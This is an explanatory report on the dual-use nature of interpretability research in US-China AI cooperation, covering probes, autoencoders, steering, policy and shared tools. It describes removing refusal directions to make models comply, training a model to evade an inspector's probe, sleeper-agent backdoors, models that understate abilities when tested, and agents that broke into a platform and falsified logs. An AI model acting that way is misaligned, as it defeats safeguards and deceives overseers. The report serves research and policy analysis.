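# The dual-use character of interpretability research in cooperation between rival states

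## What is interpretability research, and in what sense is it dual-use?

Interpretability research explains why an AI model behaves as it does by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. Much of the recent work is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the components and steps inside a model that produce a behaviour. People looking for AI projects that the United States and China could share often propose interpretability research, because it serves safety and might help each side check the other's promises. Researchers call it dual-use because the same knowledge can also help a rival in ways the other side would not welcome. How much it could help depends on what the tools do, and understanding the main ones takes little more than school algebra.

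### Weights, activations and attention

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that define the function. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to bring the predictions closer to real text. After training, they stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with every word. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model and record every activation, while a customer who uses it through a web service sees only the answers.

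Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Attention moves information from one token to another. For each token the model computes shares that add up to one and determine how much it draws from each token so far. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", "it" might take a large share from "trophy". Other parts of the layer then transform each token's vector separately, and much of the model's factual knowledge seems to be stored there.

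A developer can print out all of these numbers and still not know how the model works. The basic reason, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is that developers design the training process, which then finds the mechanisms. These mechanisms can be strange; researchers worked out only afterward that one small transformer had learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms (a way of breaking signals into waves).

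Models are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron, which is one entry in a vector of activations, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It concerns features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style. The hypothesis holds that a model stores more features than the vector has entries by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a huge number of directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so features interfere little as long as few are active at once. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed meanings can arise in other ways. Attention shares do not solve the problem either, because they show where information came from but can mislead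 about why it mattered.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect whether some property is present, for instance whether a user's request is harmful. The researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activation x for each, and fits a vector w and a constant b. (These belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own weights.) The probe's output is

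p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. The weights are w = (2, −1), the bias is b = −0.5 and the activation is x = (1.5, 0.5). The score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and sigmoid(2.0) is about 0.88.

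If the probe has done well on examples that it did not see in training, this number shows that the activation lies on the side where the harmful requests lay. The activation therefore contains information about harmfulness, or about something that goes along with it. The number can be read as an 88 per cent chance that the request is harmful only if someone has checked that the probe's probabilities match real frequencies on inputs like this one. The number also does not show that the model uses the information. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as word frequency. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real task means little. Low accuracy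 also proves little, because the property may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

A researcher can test whether the model relies on the information by removing it. One method subtracts from x the part that lies along w. In the example, w·x is 2.5 and the squared length of w is 5, so the researcher subtracts half of w and gets (0.5, 1.0). The probe's output falls to about 0.38. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered activation and looks at the text it produces. If the answer changes, the model probably depended on that direction or on something entangled with it. If the answer stays the same, the test is inconclusive, since the information may also be stored elsewhere in the model.

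### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what its maker thought to look for and could supply examples of. Researchers who want to know what else is in a model often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

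z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either off or on to some degree. The list z is several times longer than x, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the feature strengths, multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features switched on, which makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction worse.

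The features in the dictionary come without labels. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and names it. The name is a guess until someone switches the feature off and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often yields a dictionary that shares fewer than half of its features with the first. They also describe a fault called absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may not fire on "short" because a feature for that single word fires instead, so anyone who takes an inactive feature to mean that the concept is absent will sometimes be wrong.

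### Steering

Probes and autoencoders read activations. Steering changes them while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is a direction, and α sets how far and which way to push the activation along it. The usual way to get v is to average the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of its opposite. A probe's w can also be used as v. With v = w and α = −1, the activation in the example becomes (−0.5, 1.5) and the probe's output drops from 0.88 to about 0.05. That drop follows from the arithmetic alone, so evidence about the model has to come from the text it then writes.

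The best-known case is refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in several chat models strongly affects whether they refuse a request. Without any retraining, adding the direction makes a model refuse more, and removing it makes the model comply.

### What the tools can and cannot yet do

Probes have the best record on large models, and they take little compute. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested them on "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the input. The team derived the probe's direction from short exchanges in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the probe separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99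 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. The result is impressive, but the two kinds of input differed so markedly that many directions would have separated them, and a fault that nobody planted may be harder to detect.

Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some of their own developers. In 2024, OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by an autoencoder with 16 million features. Its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, according to the earlier text of Sharkey and colleagues' review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then found that plain linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the interpretability team moved its basic research away from autoencoders. Kantamneni (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders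 Useful?*, reports that adding autoencoders to simpler methods did not consistently improve results. By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up full reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, attributed the change partly to Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

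A steering direction found on one set of examples often works worse on a related task, with no sign that it has failed. Methods that trace the whole chain of steps from input to output explain more, but they need a lot of computation. According to Barez and colleagues, one such method can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model with nine billion weights, which is small by present standards. Most of these methods also explain the choice of a single token rather than a long answer. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

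Interpretability is also harder on models that use a "mixture of experts", a difficulty that bears directly on dealings between the United States and China. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Many recent models use this design, including DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 256 experts in a layer. When a researcher alters an activation, later layers may pick different experts, which makes it hard to tell what caused the change in the output. Barez and colleagues regard the field's difficulties as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but nobody can yet examine the inside of a frontier model and certify what it contains.

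### The meaning of "dual-use"

In export-control law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. Computer-security researchers use the term more broadly. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies it to encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, which protect dissidents and journalists but also serve criminals. This report uses the broader sense because it suits interpretability better. Interpretability is dual-use because the same finding or tool can make AI safer and also give a rival something its partner would rather it did not have, whether or not that has a military use.

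Interpretability research is most obviously dual-use because it can lead to better or cheaper models. Safety researchers call it capability spillover when their work makes AI systems more powerful or more efficient. In interpretability this is partly intended. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and cheaper inference (running a finished model) among the field's goals, alongside monitoring for dangerous behaviour. Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the best techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. How much they have improved models so far is disputed.

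A rival can also use interpretability tools to tighten its control over what its own models say. Steering can make a medical chatbot stop agreeing with patients who play down their symptoms, but it could also make a chatbot avoid a political subject. Barez and colleagues observe that knowledge editing, which rewrites a particular fact in a model's weights, can insert falsehoods as readily as it corrects errors. Unlike the harm from capability spillover, this harm can occur without the rival gaining power relative to other states, and it may fall on the rival's own citizens, so a government that thinks only about relative power could overlook it.

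Interpretability tools can also reveal how someone else's model works. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. Anyone can get it for an open-weight model by downloading the weights, while the developers of closed models keep it to themselves. An examiner with this access can look for the mechanism behind a model's refusals and write requests that do not trigger it, or compare a base model with its later version to see what the developer's further training added. Who gains from sharing such methods depends on whose models are open, because rivals can examine more of a state's models if its companies publish their weights.

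The protective uses rely on the same operations. One is finding hidden faults, such as a backdoor or a habit of cheating on tasks that developed during training. The other is checking claims, including verification between states. Suppose a developer says it has removed the knowledge of how to make a nerve agent from its model. An inspector who can only question the model may find that the knowledge remains, but cannot show that it is gone. Barez and colleagues count proof of absence among the tasks that most need evidence from inside the model. They also warn that current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does, so an inspector who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

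These protective uses are still mostly unproven. In August 2025 Potts, a defender of the field, wrote that he had no safety success story to point to. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knows, OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without help from an analysis of the model's internals.

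Barez and colleagues call these techniques "inherently dual-use" but do not think this justifies restricting the research. They argue that openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and that knowledge of complex systems has often strengthened both defenders and attackers. That argument concerns developers and the people who try to break their models. It applies less easily to two governments that each judge their own position against the other's, since a discovery that makes both sides' models safer can still be unwelcome to the side that thinks it had more to lose.

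## Why do scientists propose interpretability as something rivals can share?

Scientists who want rival states to share interpretability research mostly rely on a broader argument about AI safety research. It has three premises: both rivals face the same dangers from AI, safety research gives neither a competitive edge, and some of it produces tools each side could use to check the other's promises. If all three are true of interpretability, a government loses little by sharing it and gains some protection. The premise about competition is the doubtful one, because the analysis scientists cite to support it does not cover interpretability.

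### The three premises

The premise about shared danger has the most historical precedent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, collect cases in which enemies helped each other with dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It could share them because both sides stood to gain from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

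Accidents with AI can cross borders too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, observes that if agents did the same to Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not under attack.

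Weak safety work in one country also affects the other through open-weight models. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put these models between 3 and 12 months behind the frontier. They call misuse of these models a shared international problem, since safeguards are fairly easy to remove and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. An American hospital that builds on a Chinese open model benefits if the Chinese developer knows how to find hidden faults in the model.

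The second premise is that the research is pre-competitive, meaning that competitors can share it because none expects it to directly win them customers or an advantage. Interpretability seems to fit. Learning which direction in a model's activations controls refusals does not in itself give a company a better product. But people in the field also hope the research will lead to cheaper and better models, and companies have begun to sell interpretability tools, so the label fits less well than it once did.

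Joint research on verification has a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits, including in the Joint Verification Experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping arms control agreements. They expect that rivals who develop a checking method together will trust it more and so be readier to use it. At a track II dialogue (unofficial talks between private experts) in Venice, Western and Chinese academics raised verification research as a possible joint project. Interpretability seems relevant because it might one day prove that something is absent from a model, which questioning the model cannot do.

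The premises about competition and verification are in tension, because a tool that can expose a broken promise inside a rival's model can probably also expose something about how that model works. The better the tool is at detecting broken promises, the harder it is to believe that sharing it, along with the access it needs, has no downside.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from China and the West have twice set out a common agenda for AI safety research at meetings in Singapore. The first meeting, in April 2025, produced a document that sorted the research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after deployment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the official page of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), describes this document as a living text that should encourage international research collaboration. The second document,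 published in July 2026 after a meeting that May, adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse that the other three do not prevent.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 document. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and four scientists from Chinese institutions: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed as individuals, and their views do not commit their employers. Staff of public bodies in Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU also took part, as did two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry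 ministry. The list includes nobody from a US government body or from DeepSeek.

The executive summary singles out three research priorities in light of the past year: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. It does not list interpretability as a separate priority, but systems that resist oversight are probably the best reason to want it. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may then understate their harmful abilities, which can mislead a tester who sees only their answers. The report calls for methods that still work in that situation.

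Section 2.3 of the 2026 document covers verification, which its subtitle describes as "Assessing if the system works as specified". Here a developer checks that its own system does what it should, for example by having testers attack several AI agents that work together. A state checking whether a rival has kept an agreement has a harder problem, because the system's owner may be trying to deceive it. Experts can agree on how developers should test their own products without agreeing that China and the United States should inspect each other's.

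In a note for policymakers, the writers say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned is often in the interest of all countries and serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". "Often" and "much" leave room for exceptions, and the writers exclude areas of sensitive intellectual property in the executive summary. They cite no source for the claim about cost, but they cite Bucknall and colleagues for the related claim that research on managing AI's risks is often of mutual interest. That paper is not fully independent, because its authors include Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 document, as well as Bengio, Bucknall, Siddiqui and Fazl Barez, who all contributed in Singapore.

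### What sharing interpretability could cost

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of cooperation between rivals and apply them to four areas: verification mechanisms, protocols (shared procedures and best practices), infrastructure and evaluations. They judge cooperation on verification and protocols to be less difficult than on the other two. Interpretability is not one of the four areas, and the paper was not meant to settle which areas suit cooperation best, so judging whether interpretability is suitable requires applying the four risks to it.

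Cooperation could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made models more useful. A state that wanted such gains for itself would not want to share them. Bucknall and colleagues think that much verification research avoids this problem because it only confirms claims that somebody has already made. Measuring how much computation went into a training run, for instance, does not improve the model. They make an exception for methods that could uncover properties of a system unknown to its developers.

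Much of interpretability falls under that exception, since researchers largely do it to find out what nobody knows about a model. A probe can be limited to a property that both sides have named in advance, but a sparse autoencoder also turns up features that nobody asked about, and a developer might use some of them to improve the model. By the standard of Bucknall and colleagues, such a probe is close to a verification mechanism, while the autoencoder is closer to open-ended research.

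Even if models worldwide improved only a little, the rival's might improve more. Bucknall and colleagues call this a differential advance, and it worries whichever state thinks it is ahead. They warn that verification methods can cause it by uncovering unknown properties of a model, and they propose restricting checks to information that all parties already have. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allow unarmed observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An agreed probe could serve as such a sensor. But a probe needs activations, and an inspector who obtained them could also study them for other purposes. Models that need less computing power would also matter most to the side that is short of chips, an objection that RAND Corporation analysts have raised in connection with export controls.

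Cooperation can also expose sensitive information, but sharing interpretability methods carries less of this risk than sharing results. The general formula for a probe is a line of algebra that reveals nothing about any particular model. The examples used to train a probe can be sensitive, however, since a good probe for knowledge of nerve agents would need texts that contain such knowledge, and a government might be unwilling to share them. Bucknall and colleagues see the same difficulty in evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. Research that depends on a company's unreleased model could also reveal the model's design.

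Finally, cooperation could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues imagine a rival that helps to build a verification tool and hides a backdoor in it, so that it can later pretend to comply. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Openness helps outsiders find backdoors, but publishing an interpretability probe could also help the inspected state evade it. A state that knows exactly which direction the probe reads could, in principle, train its model to keep forbidden knowledge out of that direction while retaining it elsewhere. Methods for getting past a model's refusals are more immediately dangerous, since a partner could use them on any model whose weights it has.

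How much a state gives up by sharing interpretability research therefore depends on what it shares. It gives up little by sharing a general method that is already public, and Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning supports sharing a check on a property agreed in advance. Their reasoning gives much less support to joint exploration of what a frontier model contains, where many interpretability researchers would expect to make the interesting discoveries.

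### Topics for unofficial talks

In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) asked which subjects American and Chinese experts could discuss without leaking anything sensitive. They were concerned about two kinds of leak. An expert might spread knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use power, which they call proliferation. He might also reveal, against his government's wishes, how capable his country's systems already were. He could reveal this without mentioning any model, for example by describing a test that makes sense only for a system that has reached a certain level.

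Their summary recommends three technical subjects. Multi-agent safety concerns interactions between AI systems, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped disrupt financial markets. Power aversion means preventing systems from seeking excessive influence, which might make them less capable. Anomaly detection identifies unusual behaviour, and Guest and Williams regard it as a safeguard that does little to improve performance.

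The full section on technical methods discusses the same three subjects and does not mention interpretability. Interpretability appears in a footnote to the passage on proliferation, as an example of safety research that can make systems fundamentally more capable. Guest and Williams write there that safety-motivated interpretability work "seems to have contributed" to models that can take in longer texts. In the main text, they add that many insights from technical safety research probably help a rival at least somewhat, which is much less reassuring than "little to no competitive cost".

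This does not mean that interpretability should be kept out of such talks. The three subjects are examples, and Guest and Williams consider it low-risk to discuss published research because a rival can already read it. They recommend discussing published work on deceptive language models that keep their hidden behaviour after safety training, the kind of "sleeper agent" on which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their probes. A published probing method would seem to be low-risk as well. Guest and Williams are more cautious about findings from unreleased models, though they admit that talks would be more productive if participants could mention them.

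They also raise a risk that is not among the four Bucknall and colleagues describe. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a technique that American researchers would use to prevent misuse may be used in China to prevent political dissent. They advise experts to consider, before sharing such a technique, what kinds of misuse the other side would use it to prevent. Steering is an obvious technique to ask this about.

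### Where the official dialogue stands

Governments have agreed on much less than the scientists did in Singapore. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two heads of state agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In September 2026, the two countries held the first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, during the eighth round of those talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

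After the summit between Trump and Xi in Washington later that month, each government published a short text on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The governments said they would exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, meet again in November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The texts differ mainly in the name of the talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions interpretability, verification or joint research.

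The plans for November were a little more specific. The Straits Times reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They also meant to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and manage misuse. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Interpretability could become part of these exchanges through testing, if the testers had white-box access. But Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations among the harder subjects for rivals to cooperate on. Guest and Williams point out that testers often have to draw out a model's dangerous ability to measure it, and governments may not want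 to teach each other that skill.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump afterwards announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent reported a more definite understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Interpretability would be of limited use for monitoring, because whether a person approved an attack is a matter of orders and procedures, which examining a model's activations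 would not reveal.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners had also signed a declaration on AI supply chains that lists "knowledge" among the sensitive technologies they want to protect. That term is broad and could cover interpretability findings. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

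The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, with the agenda, participants and topics still under discussion, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Economic officials run the dialogue, and experts who spoke to VOA did not expect it to cover technological cooperation. The incident channel may still involve some scientists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the channel to need technical staff, who could work through the two countries' existing AI safety institutions.

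## How much interpretability work do American and Chinese researchers already share?

American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal of interpretability work, and hardly any of it depends on an agreement between them. They publish code, model weights and trained autoencoders, which people in the other country download and build on. Joint projects are much less common. The official dialogue has not produced any joint research, so this informal exchange is the best available example of what rivals share in practice.

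### The tools and their users

To study a model's internals, a researcher needs public weights and software that can record and change activations. American and Chinese laboratories release both for free.

| Tool | Makers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom | Reading and changing activations in many open models |
| nnsight | David Bau's group, Northeastern University | The same, including on models too large for the user's own machine |
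| SAELens | Joseph Bloom and others | Training and loading sparse autoencoders |
| Neuronpedia | Decode Research | Browsing features and attribution graphs on a website |
| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and colleagues | Tracing which features led to an output |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS group, Fudan University | Ready-made autoencoders for Meta's Llama |
| EasyEdit | Zhejiang University | Rewriting facts in a model and steering it |
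| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba's Qwen Team | Ready-made autoencoders for Qwen models |

Interpretability software works in much the same way whichever country a model comes from. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the TransformerLens library and a single graphics card to study how models from Alibaba, Google and Meta count characters. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically describes attribution graphs (diagrams of the steps from input to output), ran on Llama and on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

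Open-source licences make it easy to share interpretability tools. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a tool for finding where a model stores a fact, builds on circuit-tracer and includes an altered copy of the interface that Anthropic wrote for its own graphs. Both are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute code. A laboratory in Shanghai could do the same without asking Anthropic, which might never find out.

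Not all the Western tools are American. German and Canadian public bodies, along with private foundations, supported *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training the networks that circuit tracing needs. Western use of the Chinese tools is harder to show. *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for building and repeating interpretability experiments, cites both versions of EasyEdit, as well as Stanford's pyvene library. Its developers therefore knew of the Zhejiang work, but the citations are weak evidence that they used it.

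### How sparse autoencoders crossed the border

Sparse autoencoders are the easiest method to follow from one country to the other. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to sparse coding research of the 1990s, and researchers adapted it to language models in 2023. The version that spread to China dropped the penalty λ‖z‖₁. It keeps only the k largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

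If four features have strengths 2.1, 0.3, 1.4 and 0.9 and k is 2, the result is 2.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. The researcher can therefore directly set how many features may be active, instead of adjusting λ by trial and error as before.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this rule in 2024 for their GPT-4 autoencoder. They also had to deal with "dead" features, which never switch on and so waste space in the dictionary. Their training loss was

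L = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) L_aux

where L_aux measures how badly the dead features rebuild the part of x that the active ones missed. Making it smaller brings dead features back into use.

In August 2024 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features for its open Gemma 2 models. It used a different rule for switching features on, but others followed its example of covering every layer of a model once and releasing the results publicly. This spares other researchers the expense of training their own autoencoders.

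Two months later, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) at Fudan did this for an American model. In *Llama Scope*, they modified the Top-K method and trained 256 autoencoders covering every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They published the autoencoders and their training tools. Americans who study Llama can therefore use autoencoders that a Chinese university built with a method an American company had helped to develop.

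In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team published *Qwen-Scope*, which offers 14 groups of autoencoders for seven Qwen models. The team used Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, including its weight of 1/32, and credited them for it. It also followed Marks and colleagues in discarding extremely large activations during training. For Qwen3-8B, these autoencoders represent an activation of 4,096 numbers as at most 50 or 100 active features from a dictionary of about 64,000.

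The Qwen Team also built dictionaries up to 64 times as wide as the activation for two mixture-of-experts models, whose design makes interpretability harder. It then used the features in its own work on the models, for example to stop Chinese words from appearing in English answers.

In June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* added autoencoders for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, because Qwen-Scope had covered mostly base models. It presents its release as a successor to Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. Through these releases, the method returned to Western researchers with more models covered and more uses worked out.

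It is less clear whether they adopted the Chinese changes to the method itself. Later papers such as *MoRFI* (2026) cite Llama Scope, but that does not show that anyone adopted Fudan's version of Top-K. Part of what came back was a more developed version of a tool that some of its best-known Western users, such as DeepMind's interpretability team, had come to doubt.

This kind of exchange predates the current rivalry over AI. In 2015 Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, introduced deep residual networks, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an example of the global effect of American investment in Chinese AI. Transformers also use residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope read that total.

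### What the counts show

The clearest figures on how often researchers use the other country's models come from WIRED magazine's analysis of more than 5,000 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and that Qwen models were part of more than 60 from American authors. About 3 per cent of the papers, or roughly 150, involved collaboration between institutions in the two countries. Researchers seem to have used the other country's main open models about as often as they wrote papers together, though a joint paper could be counted more than once in these figures.

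These figures cover all AI research at one conference. The use of foreign models is probably more common in interpretability, because the work depends on models with public weights, and many of the strongest of those are Chinese. The rate of co-authorship in interpretability is harder to guess from these figures.

Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers and kept that place, but that Americans wrote a significant majority of their safety papers without any foreign co-author. The data leave out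 2023 and 2024 because they were incomplete, so they don't cover the period after ChatGPT made AI a subject for heads of state.

Chinese researchers do a lot of safety work. On its AI safety page, the observatory counts 11,829 English-language articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Annual output grew by 66 per cent in the United States and by 365 per cent in China over the period, and only Carnegie Mellon University produced more articles than Tsinghua. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the observatory calls its numbers fuzzy estimates and notes that they cover only articles with English titles or abstracts, which probably leaves out some Chinese work. The numbers also cover all of AI safety, which is much broader than interpretability.

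American and Chinese researchers may mix less when they set the field's agenda, though the evidence is slight. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers the whole field, including the autoencoder methods that Fudan and Alibaba work on, but none of its 27 authors lists an institution in mainland China. Their affiliations are in Europe, North America and the Middle East.

### What the law allows

Most of this exchange is legal in the United States because export rules do not cover published research. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, restrict the transfer of many dual-use technologies, but they do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Code on a public website under the MIT licence seems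 clearly to meet that test.

The exemption starts before publication. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference if the aim is to publish it, according to the same section on the BIS website. Some encryption software and the technology for making firearms remain controlled even when public, but no such exception applies to interpretability.

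Joint projects also rely on the fundamental research exemption in § 734.8 of BIS's export rules. It covers technology that arises during research if the researchers intend to publish it, but not controlled technology that someone gives them to do the research. A Stanford group and a Fudan group could look for a refusal direction in Qwen together and compare results as they went. If an American company gave them controlled, unpublished technology for the project, the company might need a licence even though the results were exempt.

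The rules also briefly covered some model weights. In January 2025 BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the framework and rescinded it in November 2026, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

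The rule that rescinded it also restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. It applies only above a set amount of computing power. It could affect a Chinese company that rents a large foreign data centre to train and study its biggest models, but a study that fits on one graphics card would be far below the threshold. The rule does not limit the sharing of papers or code.

Universities have more reason to worry about the exemption for fundamental research. A Reagan-era directive, still in force, keeps the results of such research unrestricted as far as possible. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* points to signs that Washington may narrow the exemption for projects or partners it considers risky, especially those linked to China. A narrower exemption would hurt joint projects more than downloads of published code, which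 do not depend on the exemption.

In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would not accept papers from any entity under American sanctions. The law had not changed, but the conference had read it too broadly. Its policy linked to a government search tool that covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, The Transmitter reports. Chinese professional bodies withdrew travel funding and called for a boycott. NeurIPS apologised and reversed the policy within days, Baptista reported for Reuters, but according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the damage to scientific ties continued, and some Chinese scientists refused invitations to help run the review of new papers.

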